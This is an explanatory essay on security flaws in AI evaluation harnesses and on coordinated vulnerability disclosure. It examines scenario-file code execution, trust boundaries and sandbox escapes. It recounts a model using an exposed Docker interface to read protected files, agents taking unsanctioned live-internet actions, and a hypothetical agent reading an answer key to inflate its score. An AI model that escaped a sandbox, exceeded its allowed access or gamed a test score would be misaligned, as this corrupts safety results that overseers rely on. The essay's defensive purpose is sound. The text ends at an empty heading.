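# Vulnerabilities in AI safety testing tools and how they should be disclosed

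## What an evaluation harness is and how vulnerabilities are disclosed

An evaluation harness is the software that runs tests on an AI model. It loads the tasks, calls the model, executes the actions the model outputs, scores the result and stores a log. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers use harnesses to find out what a model can do, particularly whether it can do dangerous things such as break into computers. Like all sizable software, harnesses have vulnerabilities, which are defects that let someone break a protection the software should provide. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting such a defect first to the people who can fix it and later to everyone who runs the software. The practice is decades older than AI testing, and its customs come from handling vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and network equipment.

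Inspect is an open-source harness made by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Users can choose from AISI's collection of more than 200 ready-made tests or write their own. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute has helped its American counterpart, CAISI, and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, adopt Inspect's sandbox plug-ins. A defect in a tool like this can therefore affect several organisations that test advanced models.

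### One test, from file to viewer

*Sandboxing*, a page of AISI's documentation for Inspect, describes a toy test. The harness puts a file named bar.txt into an isolated environment and prompts the model to say whether the file is there. The correct answer is "Yes".

A scenario file describes a test, and organisations often share these files with one another. In Inspect, the file is a Python program. The user runs it with the command `inspect eval`, which AISI describes as finding and running the test inside the file. The file's author may be a colleague or a stranger, and their code runs with the user's permissions on the host, the machine where the harness runs. It can read the user's files and open network connections. The same folder may also contain a file that defines the isolated environment, which Inspect finds and uses automatically.

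That environment is the sandbox, usually a container (a walled-off set of processes on a shared machine) or a virtual machine. The toy test asks for a Docker container, but only part of the test runs inside it. AISI warns that the code of tools, agents and scorers still runs as part of the evaluation process, and that only the work this code explicitly sends through the sandbox interface runs in the container. The evaluation process can still reach the internet when the container's network is cut off.

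The harness then sends the question to the model, usually on a company's server, and authenticates with an API key. The instructions for Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a shared set of hacking challenges, suggest keeping that key in a file called .env in the working directory, where the scenario author's code could read it. The model returns text, which can't do anything until the harness acts on it.

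In the toy test, the model asks for a directory listing and names the directory. The tool that handles this request runs on the host and passes a single command into the container. The container's settings determine what the command can reach. Inspect's automatically generated configuration gives the container no network access. But a configuration supplied with the scenario replaces the generated one completely, and Docker Compose, which reads it, allows outbound internet traffic by default. Inspect also has a "local" setting with no isolation, which AISI's *Sandboxes* reserves for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox.

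The result of the command then travels back to the host, a step that is easy to overlook. A trust boundary separates inputs that a program may obey as instructions from inputs that it must treat only as data. Everything that leaves the container must be treated as data, since the model may have shaped it. Even ordinary file handling can break this rule. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that, until a release of 15 October 2026, Inspect's function for reading a file out of a Docker container used the host to unpack archives that the agent could control.

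The scorer now compares the model's answer with the expected "Yes". The scorer runs on the host, and the scenario's author chose or wrote it, but the text it reads comes from the model. A more elaborate scorer may run a program in the sandbox or ask a second model to grade the answer, so the tested model's output can go through several steps before it becomes a score.

Inspect writes the whole episode to a log, by default in a folder on the host. The log mixes text from the author, the model and the container, and Inspect reads it again whenever someone recomputes a score. This could make Inspect import files named in the log, and importing a Python file runs it. AISI removed that behaviour in two releases at the end of October 2026. On older versions, a log from a stranger warrants about as much suspicion as a stranger's scenario file.

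The last component is the log viewer, a small web server that shows the logs in a browser. According to AISI's *inspect view*, it listens by default on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach, but a user can change one option to open it to remote connections. The logs include text the model wrote, so the viewer displays that text in the tester's browser. Releases in October 2026 let users show all of the model's writing as plain text, without media or clickable links, and made the viewer enforce a browser policy that restricts what a page may load and run.

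### Three possible attackers

The walk through the test turns up three parties who might abuse a harness, and they start from very different places.

Whoever writes a scenario file is in the best position to attack, because their code runs on the host from the start and has no sandbox to escape. To a lesser degree, this is also true of others who supply material that comes with the file, such as the publisher of a container image. AISI points out that an image's label can refer to a different image after an update, and explains how users can pin an exact version.

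The model under test starts inside the sandbox and can send only text and commands. Calling it an attacker doesn't imply malice, since it may attack the harness simply because the harness blocks the quickest way to a high score. In its toolkit announcement, AISI gave accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern at the time. It also described research into defences against models that deliberately attack their sandboxes, and named injection attacks on Inspect's own Python code as a possible future risk. Accidents and attacks have since become harder to tell apart. AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge.

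An outsider who can reach the harness over a network starts with only its address. By default, Inspect's viewer does not accept remote connections. If someone has enabled them on a shared server, the outsider may be able to read logs, which can contain test questions and their answers.

A protection that works against one of these three may do nothing against another. Since 14 October 2026, Inspect has refused by default to give a Docker container write access to folders on the host. This is a real obstacle for a model, which might otherwise rewrite the next test's configuration to give itself more privileges. But a hostile scenario author can turn the refusal off, because the setting is in the container configuration, which the author may write. So calling a harness "secure" or "vulnerable" means little without specifying the attacker.

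### How a harness differs from ordinary developer software

An evaluation harness is unusual in where the code it runs comes from. Build tools and package installers also run other people's code, but a package has a publisher, a version number and perhaps some reviewers. In an agent test, the system being tested generates the commands during the test, and the tester doesn't yet know how that system behaves. The harness runs these commands on purpose, because the test consists of running them.

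In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) conclude that a test of hacking skill needs an environment more secure than the target inside it, since otherwise the environment is easier to attack. They distinguish "inner protections" (the model's trained reluctance to misbehave) from "outer protections" (the architecture around it), and argue that current security benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. I see no good reply to this for cyber evaluations, where testers ask the model to think like an attacker and then hope it will attack only the approved target. The argument is weaker for a test of, say, arithmetic.

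Testers' API keys matter too, because they may give access to a model that the public can't use, or to one without its usual safeguards. Someone who steals an ordinary developer's key gets roughly the computing time that can be charged to it. In the cyber challenge mentioned above, one of the models was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the classifiers that block misuse switched off.

A vulnerability in the harness can also corrupt the test result. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a fictional benchmark, BrokenBench, which asks an agent to find flaws in a set of programs. The agent notices that its container can reach the host's container management interface, uses it to read the answer key, and gets every program right without analysing any of them. The only damage is a wrong score, but a company or regulator may use that score in deciding whether to release a model. Scores can be wrong in either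 direction, and in a test of dangerous abilities, a falsely low score is worse. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated its published capability estimates. This catches a good deal, but it relies on the transcript being accurate, and the transcript also comes from the harness.

### The vocabulary of disclosure

*Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), usually cited as ISO/IEC 29147, defines a vulnerability as behaviour or conditions that violate "an implicit or explicit security policy". The standard is published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under this definition, a vulnerability is a defect that lets someone break a security property the product is supposed to keep, such as the secrecy of a key or the integrity of a score. The word "implicit"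 causes trouble in practice because, when a harness has no written statement of what it is meant to withstand, two reasonable people can disagree about whether a behaviour violates its policy.

ISO/IEC counts configuration errors among the causes of vulnerabilities. A separate term, misconfiguration, is still useful for an unsafe setting in one installation of a product that may itself have no defects, because different people have to fix the two problems. A developer can repair a defect for every user with one new release, but only the owner of a badly configured server can fix that server. For example, opening a log viewer to an untrusted network is a misconfiguration.

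The finder is the person, organisation or automated system that discovers a vulnerability. The standard's term is "reporter", which fits better when a machine makes the discovery and a human writes the email. The maintainer, or "vendor" in the standard, is whoever is responsible for fixing the tool, from a large company to a single volunteer. A coordinator is a third party that passes information between them, which helps most when a maintainer doesn't answer or when one defect affects several products. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

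AI researchers often don't know that coordinators such as CERT/CC exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's forms accept reports only about each company's own systems, while CERT/CC accepts reports about any system. But awareness of coordinators was even lower among AI researchers than among software security experts. This matters for harnesses because someone who finds a defect in one while running a benchmark is quite likely to be an AI researcher.

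An embargo is the period in which those who know about a vulnerability keep it private, normally so that the maintainer can prepare a fix. It ends with a security advisory, a public notice of what is vulnerable, how severe the problem is, and what users must do. The advisory usually includes a CVE identifier, a number from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that everyone can refer to the same defect. It often also includes a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 based on a fixed list of the vulnerability's properties. The score measures how bad an attack could be, not how likely anyone is to try one.

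### From secrecy to coordination

For a long time, people who found vulnerabilities disagreed about whether to make them public at all. Those in favour of secrecy argued that publishing a defect informs every attacker at once, while users need weeks or months to install a fix, if one exists. Supporters of full disclosure, who from 1993 could use the Bugtraq mailing list, replied that capable attackers often knew already and that users couldn't defend themselves against defects they hadn't been told about. In their experience, companies also ignored private reports until publication embarrassed them. Publication does help attackers in the short run, but the prospect of it often gets defects fixed.

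The compromise was to report privately, give the maintainer a limited time, and then publish. By the early 2000s this was called "responsible disclosure". The name soon caused problems because it implies that a finder who publishes early is irresponsible, but implies nothing about a maintainer who leaves a report unaddressed for a year. Microsoft replaced the phrase in 2010 with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", and many others have done the same. The newer term means that a finder reports a vulnerability privately and publishes it on a schedule agreed with those who must fix it, without implying who is to blame if this arrangement fails. The older term is still used, for example by the AI researchers who asked Longpre and colleagues where to send a flaw in order to follow "responsible disclosure practices".

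Two ISO/IEC standards cover the maintainer's side of this work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, including how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories and fixes. ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers the steps in between, in which the vendor investigates the report, ranks it against other work, and develops and tests a fix. Both are addressed to vendors rather than finders, and 29147 applies to vendors that choose to practise disclosure. ISO/IEC confirmed 29147 in 2024 and now lists it as due for revision.

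The first of the two standards requires a vendor's disclosure policy to give a preferred way to make contact. A disclosure timeline is optional, as is any statement about the finder's legal position. Such limited requirements are probably sensible in a standard meant for every kind of product, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that no single fixed process could suit every case. But a harness maintainer can comply fully and still leave a finder with no idea how long to wait.

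## When code in a scenario file is a feature and when it is a vulnerability

Someone who reports that a scenario file can run code on the host may be told that this is intended. An Inspect scenario file is a Python program, so it is expected to run code. But security companies have published advisories about similar tools solely because loading a file ran code. A finder has to know whether the behavior is a feature or a vulnerability before discussing embargoes or fixes.

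Whether code in a scenario file is a feature or a vulnerability depends on where the trust boundary between instructions and data lies. A vulnerability has to violate some security policy. If a maintainer's policy is to trust whole scenario files, code in those files doesn't violate it, though this doesn't settle whether users should accept the policy.

### The argument that configuration is code

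Maintainers of developer tools often hold that configuration is code. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The operator, meaning the person who runs the tool, chooses which file to load.
2. Choosing a file authorises whatever it runs.
3. Anyone who can supply the file could do the same harm in another way.
4. So a tool that runs code from the file has no vulnerability.

The view is common outside AI. Groovy is a programming language that developers embed in other software. Apache Groovy's *Threat Model* states that Groovy is not a sandbox, that nobody should give it untrusted input, and that the developer who embeds it is responsible for securing its use. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, likewise reject reports of attacks that depend on tricking a user into running a crafted command line. According to *Not a security issue* (2026), this is one of sixteen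 exclusions in curl's disclosure policy, which also help filter reports.

There are strong arguments for this view in the case of harnesses. A test of programming skill may need a scorer that compiles the model's answer and runs it, and no fixed list of settings could cover every scorer that researchers want. Once authors can write a scorer in Python, blocking another way for their file to run Python adds no security. A partial filter might even do harm if it leads users to stop reading files before loading them.

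### Testing the premises

Operators choose the files they write themselves or read before running, but someone who downloads a test from a shared collection chooses only a name. The company Hugging Face hosts a large public collection of datasets and models. *Load*, a guide to its datasets library, shows how to load a dataset by name and, optionally, pin an exact version. An operator who doesn't pin a version gets the owner's latest upload, and so may inspect a harmless file in March and run a different one in June.

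Automated testing can load a scenario file that nobody on the project chose. Many software projects run their tests whenever anyone proposes a change. Because the project's owner has chosen to test every proposal, a stranger whose proposal edits a scenario file decides what the harness loads. Often nobody looks at the file before it runs.

Whether choosing a file authorises its contents depends on what the operator could reasonably know about it. Everyone who runs a Python file knows that it contains code, but most people read a YAML file as a list of settings, and a CSV file is a plain table. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, argues that data processing differs from the automated systems that build and test software in awareness, not technology. Teams lock down their build machines because everybody knows that these run code, but when data processing runs code, people think of it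 as handling data. Yash Chhabria, in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, describes teams at Databricks that similarly downloaded models from public registries and treated them as inert, although loading a model file can run code. It would be odd to say that these people had authorised the code.

Documenting a feature doesn't make a service built on it safe, though it's reasonable to expect the service's developers to read the documentation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent broke into the company in July 2026 through a malicious dataset. Part of the attack used HDF5, a scientific data format in which a file can refer to data stored outside it. Hugging Face's service followed such references and returned the contents of its own local files. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, points out in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* that HDF5 ran none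 of the attacker's code and that the feature "behaved according to its documented design", though it also calls the feature risky with untrusted files. Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software, which seems the right place, because the feature is useful to scientists who exchange files with colleagues and the vulnerability was in a public service that opened strangers' files without restricting the feature.

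The premise about equal harm is true of an attacker who can already edit programs on the operator's machine, but not of most strangers who publish a test. If the harness treats their file as data, they can supply bad questions but can't read the operator's API keys. For tests of proposed changes, whether the premise holds depends on what the automated job runs. If the job already runs the project's own code, including the stranger's edits to it, a scenario file that runs code gives the stranger no new access. But if the job only takes a prompt from the proposal and sends it to a model, it still needs an API key, and code in the prompt file would let anyone who suggests a new wording steal that key.

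So the argument fails as a general rule, but not every execution of code from a scenario file is a vulnerability. If an operator downloads a Python program from a stranger and runs it, no new release of the harness can fix that. Execution is a feature if somebody with authority over the host decided that the text should run as code, even if the decision was unwise. Otherwise, the harness has a vulnerability, because it executed text that it should have treated as data.

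### What Promptfoo excludes and why

Promptfoo is an open-source test harness for applications built on language models, and is now part of OpenAI. Under its *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, operators should treat configuration files as trusted code, along with any source they configure to supply executable code. This includes custom scorers, scripts that connect to models, and templates in fields that execute code. The command-line tool runs all of this code with the user's permissions and without a sandbox.

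The rule for test inputs is narrower, because selecting a source of inputs only authorises Promptfoo to process them for the feature's "documented purpose". An operator who selects a table of questions has agreed to let Promptfoo read the questions, but not to let it run any code in the cells. Promptfoo accepts a report if the tool runs code from such data that the operator never set it up to run, or if the data gets past one of the tool's supported protections. It also accepts reports that a modest input can stall the tool's built-in processing, or that the tool discloses data to a destination the operator didn't authorise.

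Promptfoo does not accept reports of problems that require a user to run an untrusted configuration with local privileges. A malicious configuration that runs code uses the same documented feature as a benign one. Promptfoo could prevent this only by removing support for custom code or by building a sandbox, which the command-line tool doesn't claim to have. So the operator has to isolate the run and limit the secrets available to it. But in its cloud service, where Promptfoo runs the host and the customers are the untrusted parties, it treats sandbox escapes as critical.

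The list of excluded material is less convincing. An earlier version of Promptfoo's *Security Policy* warned users not to run untrusted configurations, prompt packs or pull requests (proposed changes to a project) without isolation. The current policy adds datasets, test fixtures and models, among other things. A mirrored copy of Promptfoo's SECURITY.md file lists references to datasets and references to scripts under the same heading, "Trusted configuration and explicit code execution".

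People use a harness because they don't yet trust the model. Read literally, an exclusion for untrusted models would cover anything that a tested model did to the harness. A sentence above the list prevents this reading by keeping the policy's protections in force when a configured feature processes untrusted input. But a finder who reads only the list could easily give up on a valid report. Promptfoo tells people who are unsure to report anyway, but it also asks them to explain why their finding goes beyond its trust model.

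### From a Python task to a model's answer

Cases range from files that anyone would recognise as code to text written entirely by a model. A task written in Python, as in Inspect, is the easiest to classify because the operator has chosen to run a program. A hostile author can do great damage this way, but the harness has no defect for a maintainer to fix.

A YAML file that names a function is a little harder to classify. Tasks in the open-source lm-evaluation-harness are usually YAML files. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, a field in such a file can name a Python function that prepares the dataset, writes the prompt or computes the score, and the harness then runs that function. The documentation presents this as a normal way to write a task, so it is also a feature. Still, an operator who opens only the YAML file will see the function's name and none of its code. Under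 a documented rule, the script that contains the function must be in the same directory as the YAML file, so a cautious operator can check a single folder. If a YAML file could make the harness import a script from somewhere else, it would break that rule, and the maintainers ought to accept a report about it.

A dataset on Hugging Face could once include a loading script, a Python file that downloaded and prepared the data. According to Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script*, which is still online, the datasets library at the time would run such a script only if the user passed an option called trust_remote_code. Running the script was therefore a feature for anyone who passed the option knowingly. But lm-evaluation-harness passes arguments from a task's YAML file to the same library, so the task's author could set the option there, and the operator might never notice there was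 a choice.

Hugging Face had more reason to be strict on its own servers. It disabled its dataset viewer for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing it, according to a forum reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

The library has not run loading scripts since version 4.0.0, and the current guide covers only data formats, so a dataset that runs code when loaded has exploited a vulnerability. The change also broke some existing tests. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, a user called NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, no longer loaded. Someone replied that nobody had yet had time to convert it, and another user then offered a converted copy. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user with a similar problem was advised to use a converted dataset or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Going back also makes script loading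 available again for every other dataset, which is a large risk to take for one old benchmark.

Autolabel, an open-source tool from the company Refuel that uses language models to label datasets, had a clear vulnerability. It can check the labels in a CSV file before it starts labeling. When a label was a list, the check evaluated the cell's text as Python, so any program in the cell would run. The defect has two CVE identifiers, CVE-2024-27320 and CVE-2024-27321, because it occurred in the code for two kinds of task. *Eval on CSV data allows arbitrary code execution in the ClassificationTaskValidate class* (HiddenLayer, 2024) describes how an attacker could share a malicious file as a dataset and wait for someone to load it. The attacker could then take control of the victim's machine, even if the victim had written the whole configuration.

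None of the premises justifies running code from a table of labels, as Autolabel did. The user chose a table, nothing about a label suggests that it will run, and a stranger who can supply only a table has no other way onto the host. No feature depended on executing the labels either, since Python has a standard function that reads a list without executing anything. The security company HiddenLayer first contacted Autolabel's administrators on 8 July 2024, made a last attempt on 6 September and published six days later, according to the timeline in its *Eval on CSV data allows arbitrary code execution in the MLCTaskValidate class* (2024). The advisory lists version 0.0.8 and later as vulnerable and names no fixed version.

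In September 2026, HiddenLayer reported that MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models, imports whatever module a model's metadata file specifies, without an allowlist or a trust check. This case is harder to classify because lm-evaluation-harness offers something similar as a feature. The best argument for treating the two differently is that people who load a task expect it to include scoring functions, while many people still think of a model as a large set of numbers. That argument depends on users' expectations, so it will weaken as more users learn what a model file can do.

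Prompty is Microsoft's file format for prompts, which contain text with placeholders that a template engine fills in. Template languages also allow conditions and loops, so a template falls between data and code. In Prompty's TypeScript version, the engine let a template access JavaScript internals beyond the values it had received and use them to run code on the host. Corgea's *Prompty* identifies the affected applications as those that render "untrusted, community-supplied, cloned, or LLM-generated" prompt files. Promptfoo would probably exclude a report that depended on an untrusted prompt pack. Microsoft fixed the Prompty vulnerability, and the advisory gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

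Microsoft's decision looks right, because choosing a prompt doesn't normally mean agreeing to run a program. The fix also supports this, because ordinary prompts lose nothing. Templates can still insert values, branch and loop, but they can no longer call functions or reach the language's internals. GitLab's *GHSA-w28w-gp39-m4p6* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 July and lists 0.1.5 and 2.0.0-beta.5 as the fixed versions. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73299* (2026) dates the CVE identifier to 12 August. An earlier, simpler flaw let Prompty run JavaScript from the settings block at the top of a file as soon as an application loaded the file, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-53597*.

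The last case is a model's answer, which a harness often inserts into a grading prompt for a second model to judge. Here the operator wrote the template, and the tested model supplies only the value for one placeholder. GCVE's *GHSA-6QV9-48XG-FC7F* (2025), an advisory about the LangChain library, makes the same distinction, since the vulnerability affects applications that accept untrusted templates but not those that accept only untrusted values. A model's answer can still mislead the grader, but the harness hasn't run it as code, and Promptfoo puts model output in grading prompts out of scope. If the harness rendered the finished prompt as a template a second time, however, the model's text would become template code without anyone having configured that, which is a vulnerability even under Promptfoo's rules.

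Promptfoo's policy is weakest when an operator inserts the model's answer into a field that executes code. Promptfoo calls this expected behaviour, and the operator did configure it, but probably to check the answer, not to let the model write part of the checking program. Web developers made the same mistake for years when they built database queries from visitors' text. Developers usually get the blame for this, but database libraries also added a way to accept the visitor's text separately from the query. A harness can do the same by passing the answer to the scorer as a value.

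### Safe defaults

If a tool treats configuration files as code, it may be permissive about what they do, and the operator is responsible for most of the precautions. Operators should read a downloaded file before running it, pin its version, and run it on an isolated machine that has only the keys the test needs. A job that tests strangers' proposals should not have access to any key whose leak would matter to its owner. The maintainer should still warn users clearly, preferably when they load a new file and not only in a policy that few will read.

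If configuration is data, the maintainer has to do more. The tool should parse cells without evaluating them and give templates only plain values. It should import code only when the operator asks for it on the command line, because a file's author can't change what the operator types there. Any code that a test needs should run in a sandbox. Scale AI's *Custom Function* describes a service with this kind of default, in which customers write scorers in Python and Scale AI runs them in a sandbox with a restricted set of imports. Scale AI has a strong reason to be careful, because the scorers run on its own servers.

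Strict defaults fail if they interrupt people too often. Chizhik, who recommends allowlists, predicts that people will bypass one within two weeks if it blocks normal work. No evidence supports the exact figure, but the advice to downgrade Hugging Face's library suggests that the worry is justified. A good compromise would be to run code only from files that look like code, never from tables or prompts. YAML files that name functions would remain debatable, so the harness could ask for confirmation before the first import.

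### A scanner that misses a malicious file

Some users try to avoid the problem by scanning files before they load them. ModelAudit, Promptfoo's open-source scanner for model files, examines a file without loading it and reports anything that looks malicious. If it misses a malicious file and the user then loads that file, the user doesn't get the protection they relied on the scanner for. Asking who authorised the execution doesn't help much here, because the scanner itself ran no hostile code and leaked no secret.

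No scanner detects every attack, so it would be unworkable to call every miss a vulnerability. Under ModelAudit's policy, a miss counts as a security bypass if malicious behaviour goes undetected "within a format or attack class that ModelAudit claims to cover", even if other detectors raised unrelated warnings about the same file. Ordinary gaps in malware signatures and heuristic tuning are treated as detection-quality issues. ModelAudit's maintainers rate a bypass by its practical impact. A broad, reliable bypass in a common format is usually High, while a narrow one in an obscure format is usually Low or Medium. A file that makes the scanner itself run code is always Critical, and the maintainers aim to fix the flaw within 30 days.

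This distinction is sensible because it ties a vulnerability to something the maintainer promised, but the maintainer also decides how much to promise, which weakens it. Promptfoo's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* advertises eight formats by name "and 34+ more", which exposes the scanner to many possible reports. A scanner with vaguer or more modest claims would have fewer vulnerabilities on paper and might protect its users less. The line between a narrow bypass and a missing signature is also blurry, so finders and maintainers will sometimes disagree in good faith. Promptfoo has been a finder too, with seven advisories filed against other scanners, including one for a universal bypass with a score of 10. A finder who wants ModelAudit's maintainers to accept a report should show that the scanner claims to cover the format, and that the miss happens reliably and with more than one specially chosen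 file.

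## What counts as a sandbox escape

A sandbox escape happens when code inside the sandbox gains unauthorized access to something outside it. A report that a model ran code inside the sandbox describes normal operation, because the harness puts the model's commands there to run. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats code execution inside the container as something testers grant by design, and focuses on whether the code can get out.

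### Stating the boundary

To know what somebody granted, a finder needs a list. Before a test, the operator should write down what the sandboxed process may read, write, execute and contact. For the toy test with bar.txt, the list could be very short:

- Read: anything in the container, including bar.txt.
- Write: the container's own files.
- Execute: the programs installed in the container.
- Contact: nothing.

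Any access that the list doesn't allow is an escape, even if it does no damage. If the model reads a harmless text file on the host, the isolation has failed, and the next file it reads may hold a password. A model that does serious harm using only the access on the list has not escaped.

The University of Cambridge publishes a list like this for coding agents. An agent may use the project folder it started in, a Docker service that exists only inside its virtual machine, the network as far as the current policy allows, and anything the developer explicitly brings in. It may not use the host's other files, the host's processes or Docker service, or any secret the developer hasn't passed in.

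A list also has to specify which parts of the system it covers. Anthropic explains that the sandbox built into its coding agent, Claude Code, restricts only shell commands. The agent's file tools, its connections to external tools and its hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) run directly on the host. A file tool that edits something a shell command couldn't reach has therefore not escaped the sandbox, even if the user thought the sandbox covered everything.

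Operators tend to give too little thought to what sandboxed code is allowed to read. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent can do this without escaping if the clues are in files or settings it is allowed to read.

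Many harnesses come with no list, so the finder has to infer one from the documentation and default settings. This is workable, but a maintainer can dispute an inferred boundary much more easily than a written one.

### What a sandbox shares with the host

How hard a sandbox is to escape depends largely on what it shares with the host, because anything they share is a possible way out. The table compares the three common kinds of sandbox. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and the network. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines.

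| Kind of isolation | What it shares with the host | What an escape has to get past |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction within a programming language | The running program, its memory, its permissions and the kernel | The checks on what the code may call |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel, the container software or their settings |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, through the hypervisor | The hypervisor or its settings |

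Restricting code from within its own language is the weakest of these methods. Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for building agents that act by writing Python code. One of its modules runs this code, checking it before and during execution and allowing it to use only the modules on a list. According to GitHub's *smolagents has Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in the local_python_executor.py Module* (2025), attackers could use the permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host.

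This is a common problem with restricting Python, because a module that looks harmless often holds references to others, some of which can open files or start programs. Permitting a module therefore also permits whatever the code can reach through it, which is hard to work out in advance. Hugging Face fixed this flaw in version 1.17.0, but someone may find another route. Code that gets past the checks has the same permissions as the agent program, so nothing else stops it unless the operator also runs the whole program in a container or a virtual machine.

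GitHub rates the flaw, CVE-2025-5120, as critical, and the metrics it lists give a CVSS score of 9.9. It lists the loss of confidentiality as "low", which seems too mild when the attacker can read whatever the agent program can read. The flaw counts as an escape because the restriction was supposed to isolate untrusted code. Apache Groovy's maintainers state that Groovy is not a sandbox, so they could reasonably reject a similar report.

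Containers are stronger, but they share the host's kernel. The kernel is a very large program that every container can send requests to, so one flaw in it may let code escape from any of them. Docker's *Isolation layers* contrasts containers with the small virtual machines Docker offers for coding agents, each of which has its own kernel. Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that a standard container is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. The centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the code doesn't need.

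A virtual machine doesn't protect passwords in a folder that the operator shares with it. Docker lists five layers of protection for its agent sandboxes, and the hypervisor is one of them. The other four cover the network, the Docker service, the project folder and the credentials.

### Four faults and who should hear about them

People tend to say the sandbox failed when code reaches something it shouldn't. This can mean any of four things, and a report sent to the wrong person may go unread while the problem continues.

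Some sandbox escapes exploit a defect in the isolation software. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. Anyone who finds such a flaw while using a harness should report it to runc's maintainers, because their fix will also protect people who have never run an AI test. If a fix already exists but the operator hasn't installed it, the report should go to the operator. Inspect, for example, checks that Docker has the features it needs but not whether security updates are installed, and AISI makes the operator responsible for keeping Docker, runc and the host up to date.

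**An unsafe default in the harness.** Sometimes the isolation software works, but the harness sets it up too loosely unless the user intervenes. METR runs tests on Hawk, a platform built on Inspect. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that at Hawk's "standard" level, a container defined by the task's author shares the machine's kernel by default. The author can choose stronger isolation, and Hawk's operator can change the default. Finders should report unsafe defaults to the harness's maintainer, and should do so privately if the default provides less isolation than documented. METR's documentation doesn't overstate Hawk's default isolation, and it warns users to check the final settings, so anyone who wants a safer default can ask for it in public.

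An **operator's misconfiguration** means that the settings in one installation don't match the boundary the operator intended. In a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model, the host exposed Docker's management interface by mistake. The model found the interface and used it to read protected files, as Marchand and colleagues recount from OpenAI's report. This was an escape, but Docker had nothing to fix. This kind of problem should be reported to the operator, in this case OpenAI. If many operators make the same mistake, the harness's maintainer should be told too, because the default setting probably needs to change.

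An operator may grant too much access by mistake, even when the settings are exactly what they intended. In AISI's cyber challenge in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't need to escape to do this. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm. A report about excessive access should go to whoever approved the test and can stop it. A software maintainer can't help, since a new version would grant the same access.

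The organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, made a similar distinction. Rashidi reports that entries against coding agents had to exploit a vulnerability during ordinary use. An entry did not qualify if it needed an unsafe mode, in which the user has already waived the permission checks, or if it only got the model to produce bad output without crossing a security boundary. Contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, the three target agents.

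A finder who can't tell what caused a problem can usually narrow it down by experimenting on their own machine. If the problem appears without the harness, it probably lies in the isolation software. If it appears only with the harness, even on a fresh, fully updated installation, the harness's maintainer is probably responsible. If it appears only at one organisation, that organisation is probably responsible. In every case, the finder should immediately tell any operator with a test in progress, because only the operator can stop it.

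### Checking a sandbox with SandboxEval

An operator's written list may not match what the sandbox actually allows. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 small Python tests of what untrusted code can do in a given environment. Nineteen look for information about the system, its folders and its files, 17 cover changes to files and permissions, and eight cover contact with outside services such as websites, email and cloud storage. The other seven cover dangerous operations, such as filling the disk, gaining administrator rights or shutting the machine down. To avoid damage, many of the tests check whether an action is possible without carrying it out.

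The researchers ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff already ran untrusted code as an ordinary user, limited its time and computing power, gave it read-only copies of data and blocked almost all network traffic. It also used gVisor, which places a substitute kernel between a container and the host's kernel.

Most of these protections worked. Every attempt to contact an outside service failed, as did the dangerous operations. Code could write only to a folder for temporary files and to one that mainly describes its own running processes. But the tests could read the container's environment variables (named values that a system passes to its programs), which included keys, IP addresses and hashes. This led to a review of whether the code needed them.

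If an operator's list of permitted actions lets code read everything in its container, code that reads a key there hasn't escaped. Using the key to enter an outside service would be an escape, unless the list also permitted that. Either way, the operator should remove any key the code doesn't need.

The same tests gave very different results on a research laptop, where the forced shutdown and every attempt at outside contact succeeded. Rabin and colleagues report anecdotally that individual researchers run model-written code on personal laptops with few or no protections.

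SandboxEval is good at catching settings that don't do what their owner believes, and it is practical to run after every change. Its attempts are fairly direct, though, so a determined attacker may still find a way around a setting that blocks them. Some failures also don't matter, since few operators will care whether code can read the time zone.

### Testing escapes with SandboxEscapeBench

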